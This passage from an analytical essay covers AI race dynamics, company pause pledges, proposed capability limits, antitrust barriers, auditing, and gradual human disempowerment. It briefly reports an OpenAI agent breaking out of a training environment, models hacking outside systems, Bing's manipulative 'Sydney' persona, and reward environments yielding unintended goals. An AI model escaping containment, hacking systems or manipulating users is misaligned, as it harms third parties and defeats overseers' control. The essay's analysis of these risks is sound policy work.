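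A small calculation shows how these effects compete. Suppose the chance of disaster is *b* if one of the existing companies builds superintelligence first. A careful newcomer would have a lower risk, *a*, and would win with probability *q*. Its arrival also makes the others hurry, which adds *h* to their risk. The total risk changes from *b* to

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(*b* + *h*).

Suppose AI built by the existing companies would carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and AI built by a more careful newcomer would carry a 10 per cent risk. If the newcomer wins a third of the time, it reduces the total risk only if the hurry it causes adds less than 5 percentage points to the other companies' risk. If it wins one time in ten, the limit is about 1 point. A careful company therefore does more good the more likely it is to win, which gives it a reason to keep up with the leaders, but keeping up makes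 the leaders hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third equal team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent.

The history gives some reason to think *h* was not small. OpenAI was founded in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic in response to OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, Google rushed to release its own chatbot. People who worried about AI also supplied the method that made it advance so fast. Anthropic's essay says that several of its founders worked out in 2019 how predictably AI systems improve as they get larger, and that this team led the effort to train GPT-3, from which the rest of the industry learned what larger models could do.

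It is hard to know what would have happened without OpenAI. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu were spending heavily on AI before it existed, and another laboratory could have found that larger models work better, perhaps one year later or perhaps five.

The closest thing to a test of this argument is Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and kept for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT some months later. Anthropic then began to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. People who think restraint is pointless can cite this case, because another company released a chatbot anyway. But if Anthropic had released Claude at once, the rush to release chatbots could have begun months earlier, so its restraint probably delayed that rush a little.

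Defenders of the mission have a good reply to the calculation: a careful company can make its rivals safer too. In that case *h* is negative, and the newcomer helps even if it never wins. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. He says Anthropic has always spent a substantial fraction of its effort on studying and addressing the risks and informing the public. In September 2026 he committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. A warning from a company that owns one of the best models is also hard to dismiss as ignorance. Anthropic promised in its essay to "sound the alarm" if alignment turned out to be practically impossible.

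Some of these benefits do not depend on running a frontier developer. METR, for example, examines leading models without training any. But it needs developers to give it access, and a developer founded by people worried about AI may be more willing to do so. It remains doubtful whether such companies stay careful. DeepMind gave up its independence and OpenAI took on a need to make a profit, both because staying near the frontier cost more than their founders could otherwise raise.

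### The unilateralist's curse

The mission would have a further weakness even if every founder were honest and unselfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which several parties can each start a project alone, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Each estimates the benefit separately, and some estimates are too high. The project goes ahead if even one party thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic party decides.

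If a project is in fact harmful and each of *N* parties has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If five groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one, Thomas Austin, to think that a few could do little harm.

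By the same formula, if one of the five groups withdraws, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 67 to 59 per cent. The project will probably happen without that group, but its refusal still makes the project less likely. A reduction of eight percentage points matters a great deal when the project could cause a disaster that kills billions of people.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that parties in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. A party's decision to act matters only when all the others have declined, and in that case its estimate is the highest and probably too high. In their model, where the true value of a project and each party's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a party deciding alone should act whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two parties and to 1 with four. The parties could also decide by majority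 vote. In the example with five groups, the chance that at least three are wrong is only 6 per cent. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, because that person is no more likely to be optimistic than the rest.

Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have developed the ability but thought the project was a bad idea. This problem applies fairly well to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that some people in 2015 expected alignment to be very difficult, and that none of them founded OpenAI. A vote among the heads of today's frontier developers would include only people whom the arguments for caution had not deterred. It would also exclude the billions of people who would bear most of the risk.

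One can object that progress often comes from people who ignore the majority, and one online reply to the paper on the unilateralist's curse is titled *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. *The Unilateralist's Curse* itself raises the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that in societies too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting could have done good on balance. They add that the problem is worse when the act can't be undone. By that reasoning, acting alone is much harder to justify for building superintelligence than for leaking a document.

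The 67 per cent figure assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but those of AI companies are not, because their staff read the same papers, train similar systems and move between companies. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all five groups make the same mistake, and that otherwise each has a one in nine chance of making its own. Each group is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 50 per cent. If all their errors were shared, it would be 20 per cent. That lower figure is less comforting than it looks, because all five groups would then go ahead together, leaving none to point out the mistake.

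Once one group starts, the others may decide that refusing is pointless, so a single group's error can lead the whole field to start. In the model, it also makes no difference who carries out the project, but founders with a mission believe it is safer in their own hands. This adds a second judgement on which the most confident person is likely to be wrong.

Even a low rate of error is a problem when many parties can act. Rendall and colleagues, who apply the unilateralist's curse to AI, cite a 2020 count of 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be slightly over half. But few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model, so for now the number that could go ahead is much smaller.

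### "If we slow down, China will win"

The "someone else" Altman had in mind in 2015 was Google, but in Washington it is now usually China. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplied data to AI developers, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how fear of falling behind became a powerful argument against regulating AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that companies such as OpenAI have used this argument even against copyright rules.

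Amodei told ChinaTalk that the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down was "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he wanted a limited slowdown. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them. He argues that those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

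Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what a lead in AI consists of, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. The important question is whether a country has a particular advantage, such as a cyberattack the other side cannot repel, and whether that advantage lasts beyond the next release. He also argues that Amodei's essay is contradictory, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that whichever government owns the same systems will control them.

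The argument is also weak against most of the safety measures people propose. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Most people who want a complete pause want it to bind China too. Fear of China is a reason not to stop alone for years, but a very weak reason to oppose audits or testing. A pause in America would also slow China somewhat, if Gan is right that a follower makes most of its progress by copying the leader.

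Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead over China would make AI safer, because America could spend part of it on alignment at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China waits quietly while its rival acquires overwhelming power, and if the American government spends the lead on safety. They see little sign that the present government would. A monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

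Whether China is racing at all is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a US–China race for dominance largely a fiction, told mostly in the West and often by people who gain from it. He says the race is mainly among American companies. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival. None of this proves that China would pass up a chance to lead, and its best models are only some months behind. But it does mean that American companies are treating a guess about China's intentions as fact.

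### When the argument is sound

In its most modest form, the argument is sometimes correct. An engineer who is easily replaced does little to slow AI by refusing to work on it, and a country that stops alone for long enough will probably lose its lead. A careful company can also do good by entering a race that others would run just as fast without it, as long as it stays more careful than they are. DeepMind's founders had the weakest claim to this defense, because few people were trying to build AGI in 2010, so there was hardly a race to improve. Anthropic had a stronger claim, because OpenAI and Google had already made substantial progress by 2021.

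Somebody who builds AI only because others will should welcome a rule that stops or slows everyone, so the response to such rules is one way to tell whether the argument is a reason or an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about China, arguing that a person who truly thought both a Chinese victory and a race were terrible would at least bring up a treaty. Altman offered in 2015 to support all regulation, but in May 2025 he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He could fairly say that American rules do not bind China, but they would bind Google, his original rival. Amodei does better on this test because he has asked for limits on every frontier developer in the democracies and for an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, although he wants to keep America's lead in the meantime.

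Predicting that others will build AI can also lead them to build it. If five companies each build it only because they expect the other four to, all of their predictions come true, even though none of them would have built it alone. Similarly, telling Americans that China is racing gives them a reason to speed up, which gives China a reason to start racing if it wasn't already. When such a prediction comes true, that isn't evidence that restraint would have failed, because the people who acted on the prediction never found out what their rivals would have done otherwise.

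## AI companies' promises to hold back

A developer that expects its rivals to carry on can still promise to stop or slow down under certain conditions. The promise requires little of the company until those conditions arise. Keeping it may then mean losing the company's lead, which gives managers a strong reason to change it. AI companies have made several such promises since 2018, and one of the most specific lasted less than three years.

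### One company's word

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Joining forces would mean the two teams no longer needed to cut safety to beat each other. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, and nobody outside the company can make it act. By late 2026, OpenAI was still competing, although some forecasters thought AGI was less than two years away.

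In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and it called on governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who set up xAI the same month, but no frontier developer paused.

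Anthropic made a more precise promise that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first policy of its kind. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and set the safeguards required at each level. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause the training of stronger models until they were. This is a better design than a pause of fixed length, because training continues until the danger appears and the staff know what work will end the pause. However, Anthropic wrote the levels, judged its own models and could amend the policy. In a 2024 version, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without comparable ones, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the risk.

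In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The company argued that if careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful set the pace. Under the new policy, it would publish regular risk reports and try to match or exceed its competitors' safety work. It would delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

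Chris Painter of the evaluator METR told TIME he feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists the decision among its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". This view is understandable, because Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a pledge to pause was supposed to hold despite them.

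In Anthropic's defence, it would be odd to keep a promise after coming to think it makes the world more dangerous, and the company announced the change openly. In a stag hunt, it can also be sensible to promise to hold back only if others do. But Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy at the start. Rivals deciding whether to rely on its next promise now know that it changed an earlier one.

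### A request from the staff

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI capability might soon grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their signatures do not bind any company.

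The word "employees" understates how powerful some of the signatories are. They include Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. These people could order a slowdown at their own companies, or at least argue for one from very close to the top, but they were asking for outside help. Leo Gao of OpenAI, a less senior signatory, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

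Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI developer Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two hunters who would both prefer to hunt a stag together may still chase rabbits if neither knows what the other prefers. A public list of names can therefore be useful even though it binds nobody. Schulman also wanted AI laboratories to start designing the arrangements for coordinating themselves, before the government got involved.

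The list of signatories is some of the best direct evidence that insiders think they are in a collective action problem. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a limit if somebody offered one, because signing required little of them and left the next step to the US government.

### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei turned the general request into three steps. Only the first is binding, and only on Anthropic. The company promised to embed outside evaluators among its staff to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. The second step, which depends on Anthropic's rivals and on governments, is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments, which Anthropic can do little more than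 request.

Amodei thought a pause was pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he still does not want a halt. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He also feels the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

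In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. These proposals bind no one unless Congress passes them. He again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

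Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI* describes two of them. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Reuters noted that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

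The length of the wait makes a large difference if progress comes mainly from each model helping to build its successor. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build a model with its predecessor's help. Without a wait, it can produce about four generations a year. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, or about three and a half generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it to between 150 and 180 days, or two generations a year or slightly more. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers can keep working with the older model while they wait.

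Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that investors expected this much restraint to make the company lose its lead. Amodei describes these as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, its managers can withdraw them, as they withdrew the pause.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

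On the day Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control is both the reason to go on building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles. The first is that developers should agree on shared limits, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

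Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it, so for now OpenAI is free to decide what counts as surrendering control.

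OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. Yet Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, it suspended work on its strongest models that September, "at a real competitive cost", because one of its agents had broken out of a training environment. So a company can stop alone, at least for a while and after a serious enough incident. But OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong, which is easier to justify to investors than stopping because something might go wrong.

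As a common yardstick, OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers give the model a passage and record the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each word before seeing it. (In practice they use pieces of words.) For *N* words, the average loss *L* and the perplexity are

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

perplexity = exp(*L*)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity figures in November and suggested that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to go further. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and a lower figure means better predictions. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

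Anthropic answered within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published loss figures for Anthropic's models, which companies rarely reveal, and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, but models then go through reinforcement learning, where they practise solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on the index of general capability that Anthropic uses, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

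Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat, because a developer can make a model's loss worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose one word in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives those words a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. Its perplexity rises from 10 to about 12, which might be enough to comply with a limit, although the model is almost as useful as before.

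His last worry is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue goals people didn't intend. Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments, and it says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also measure what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also think a perplexity limit would be good but less good than other ways of pacing, and that it could form one part of a better scheme. Pachocki himself had proposed "other measurements" and named several of the difficulties, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. But agreeing on the numbers is much harder than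 agreeing that a limit should have several parts, and neither company has accepted a number that would stop its next model.

### The White House accord

The only joint commitment that the heads of the leading American companies have signed is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

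1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

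The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might one day make sense, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves.

The third and fourth layers could make it harder for executives to ignore a warning, if companies carry them out seriously. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that had received those warnings directly might have acted on them. But the directors still owe their positions to the company, and no official can fine a company for ignoring the committee's findings.

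Amodei told reporters the agreement was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as closer to settled and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October. Amodei's sequel still praises his government for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it does not show either country how fast the other is developing AI. Amodei's third step depends on both governments wanting that information.

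### Who gains from the rules

Sacks has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was running a "strategy based on fear-mongering", and he accused it of regulatory capture again over Amodei's November plan. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for audits and evaluators that a small competitor might not be able to afford.

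The details of Amodei's plan fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would usually ask Congress for a single national standard that overrode stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposes both in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can build on, and says obeying it should not shield a company from liability for the harm it causes. The plan could still help Anthropic less directly, by requiring rivals to adopt practices that Anthropic has already paid for.

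The American writer Dave Karpf shares that complaint, though he disagrees with Sacks about almost everything else. Sacks thinks Amodei wants too much regulation, while Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei wants to leave too much of it to the industry. Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share offering. Altman did postpone OpenAI's offering, saying he wanted to be able to "make confident safety decisions" first, though his company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time.

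Karpf expects companies' good intentions to weaken once they become expensive, and he could cite the February decision as an example. He wants governments to write and enforce the rules without the industry shaping them. By November Amodei had moved partway towards this by asking for legislation, but he was still drafting its principles himself. Governments would need people who understand frontier training well enough to write different principles, and many of those people work for the companies.

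*The MisAnthropic Statement* raises a more basic doubt about whether a company that builds what it warns against can be a good influence on anyone. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top". For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

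Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate, so he doesn't believe the first race makes up for the second. He adds that a candidate may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

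Amodei and the signatories disagree partly about what to compare Anthropic with. Amodei compares the present with a world without Anthropic, in which less careful people led the field. The signatories compare Anthropic with what a safe company would do, a standard it could fail even if it were safer than its rivals.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Even companies that wanted to slow down together would have to consider competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. Executives can go to prison for the worst cases, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic not to release better models before a certain date could closely resemble a cartel agreement.

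A good motive may be no defence. In the 1970s an association of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety. Informal government approval may not help either. In 1940 the court ruled against oil companies that had propped up prices, although they argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved it. The White House accord may therefore offer little protection if the companies use their regular meetings to discuss how fast to develop AI.

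Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust fumes. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation against smog, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement to go slowly can harm the public as easily as protect it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it does.

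Companies have some lawful options. They can usually agree on safety standards that leave each of them free to compete, and they can lobby together for a law. Congress can exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act, and the Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements that give members a defence against antitrust claims. Each company can also hold back on its own and watch what the others do, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, because matching a rival's behaviour is legal if there is no agreement. It therefore matters that, in Kaplan's description, each laboratory would adopt Pachocki's limits individually. But the more openly companies discuss their shared limits, the more easily a prosecutor can argue that they have agreed.

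### Checking a promise

A company can break most of these promises without anyone outside noticing. Only its staff know which model helped to train which, how long they waited or what loss they measured. Suppose that a company gains 3 by secretly breaking a limit, but loses 12 if others find out. If *d* is the chance of discovery, cheating is worth

3(1 − *d*) − 12*d* = 3 − 15*d*,

which is negative only if *d* is above 20 per cent. If discovery would merely embarrass the company, at a cost of 1, *d* has to be above 75 per cent. A voluntary limit with weak penalties therefore needs much better monitoring than a law with heavy fines.

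This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish a bank that obstructs them. He doubts that evaluators can stay independent when they sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for perhaps a fifth of the pay, since many of them will eventually apply for a job there. He expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in fraud.

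METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how outside review works in practice. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. But Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see that an outside group reviewed the evidence, but they mostly have to trust METR's account of it.

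Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and any scheme of this kind faces the same difficulty, because the best evidence that a company is moving fast is often a description of how it does so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a partial solution, with public figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These figures show the pace of development without revealing the methods. The company also plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to go easy on it. For now, however, Anthropic chooses the evaluators, and a rival cannot send its own inspector.

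## Replacement by many small decisions

An evaluator inside a company can check whether its managers keep a promise, but this helps only if replacement depends on the managers' decisions. Pinker's fourth premise is likewise that AI replaces people only if someone decides that it should. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that replacement could happen without any such decision. People could lose influence step by step as AI takes over the work that institutions once needed them for, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asked.

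### What institutions need people for

Economies and governments serve people fairly well, although nobody designed them to be kind. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions can't run without people, so they have to treat them tolerably. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that people overlook it because it has always applied.

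A woman can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, whether or not they care about her. She has money mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century. If AI did her job more cheaply, she would lose her wage and, with it, her small say in what the economy produces.

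Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also have AI police, which would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

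Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read much of what circulates, so an idea could spread even if it did human readers little good. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the harm was small. The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test, because culture shapes what people want and therefore how they judge whether it serves them.

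Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between domains can work against people as easily as it can protect them. A government can regulate an industry, but companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising against limits. A measure that helps people in one domain can also weaken them in another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then rely on the state for money and the state no longer needs their taxes.

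The result could be mild or severe. In the mild version, people are richer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In the severe version, companies run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities. The mild version is much easier to believe, because the severe one also requires that nobody with power provides for everyone else, even though doing so would cost a rich economy little.

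### How review by a person disappears

Suppose several freight brokers match lorries with loads. Each booking costs a broker £90, of which £60 goes on insurance, software and other overheads, and £30 on the staff who choose the driver and the price. Competition keeps the price at about £95.

Then one broker has an AI system propose each decision, for £1, and an employee check it, for £9. Its cost falls to £70. It charges £80, which is less than its rivals spend, so they copy it or close, and the price soon settles at £75. The brokers are careful. They keep the £9 check because without it, mistakes would cost them an average of £12 a booking.

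A better model cuts the cost of those mistakes to £2. One broker stops checking and lowers its price to £68. A broker that still checks every booking spends £70 on each one, so it loses £2 per booking at that price. Its owner may value human judgement highly, but she can pay for it only until her savings run out.

| How the broker decides | Cost of deciding | Cost of mistakes | Total with overheads | Price |
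|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide | £30 | £0 | £90 | £95 |
| AI proposes, a person checks | £10 | £0 | £70 | £75 |
| AI alone, early model | £1 | £12 | £73 | Nobody offers this |
| AI alone, better model | £1 | £2 | £63 | £68 |

Now suppose that unchecked bookings also push drivers into unsafe schedules, which costs drivers and other road users £10 a booking. A check would then prevent £12 of harm for £9, so people as a whole would be better off if brokers kept the check. But the brokers bear only £2 of that harm, and the rest is an externality.

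At first, the change is easy to reverse. The former checkers are still looking for work, and a law that made every broker rehire them would raise prices by only about a tenth. Reversal becomes harder once other people and businesses rely on unchecked decisions. The checkers find other jobs, and nobody trains for work that no longer exists. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning such skills even earlier, as soon as they think AI will take the work. Factories adopt AI agents designed to get an answer within a second, at any hour, and they keep smaller stocks because deliveries are so quick. An employee who took ten minutes over each booking would now hold up production lines. This is Collingridge's control dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only after it is hard to change, except that here the harm to drivers may have been obvious all along.

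### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how well the variants spread. AI meets all three conditions because systems differ, developers base new systems on successful old ones, and customers adopt some systems far more widely than others. Traits that help a system spread therefore become common, whether or not anybody wanted them.

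Selection can transform a market even if no firm changes its policy. If brokers that don't check their bookings start with a tenth of the market and grow 20 per cent a year faster than the rest, they will have half of it after 12 years and nine-tenths after 24.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI system that helps people build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well is selfish in this sense, even if it has no desires. Hendrycks thinks machines are now going through natural selection, much as Butler suggested in 1863. Zador and LeCun think machines never went through it and therefore lack a drive to dominate.

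But selection favours whatever the selectors reward. People bred wolves into dogs, which are more docile, and customers have good reason to avoid an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers. The argument is more convincing for traits that buyers can't see or that they like, such as being so useful that nobody can manage without the system.

### Researchers who automate their own work

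The clearest present case is recursive self-improvement, because frontier developers are handing their own research to AI agents. It fits the theory imperfectly, because OpenAI has decided to automate this work and has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But nobody has announced that people should lose control of the results, and OpenAI says the automated researcher should work under human supervision.

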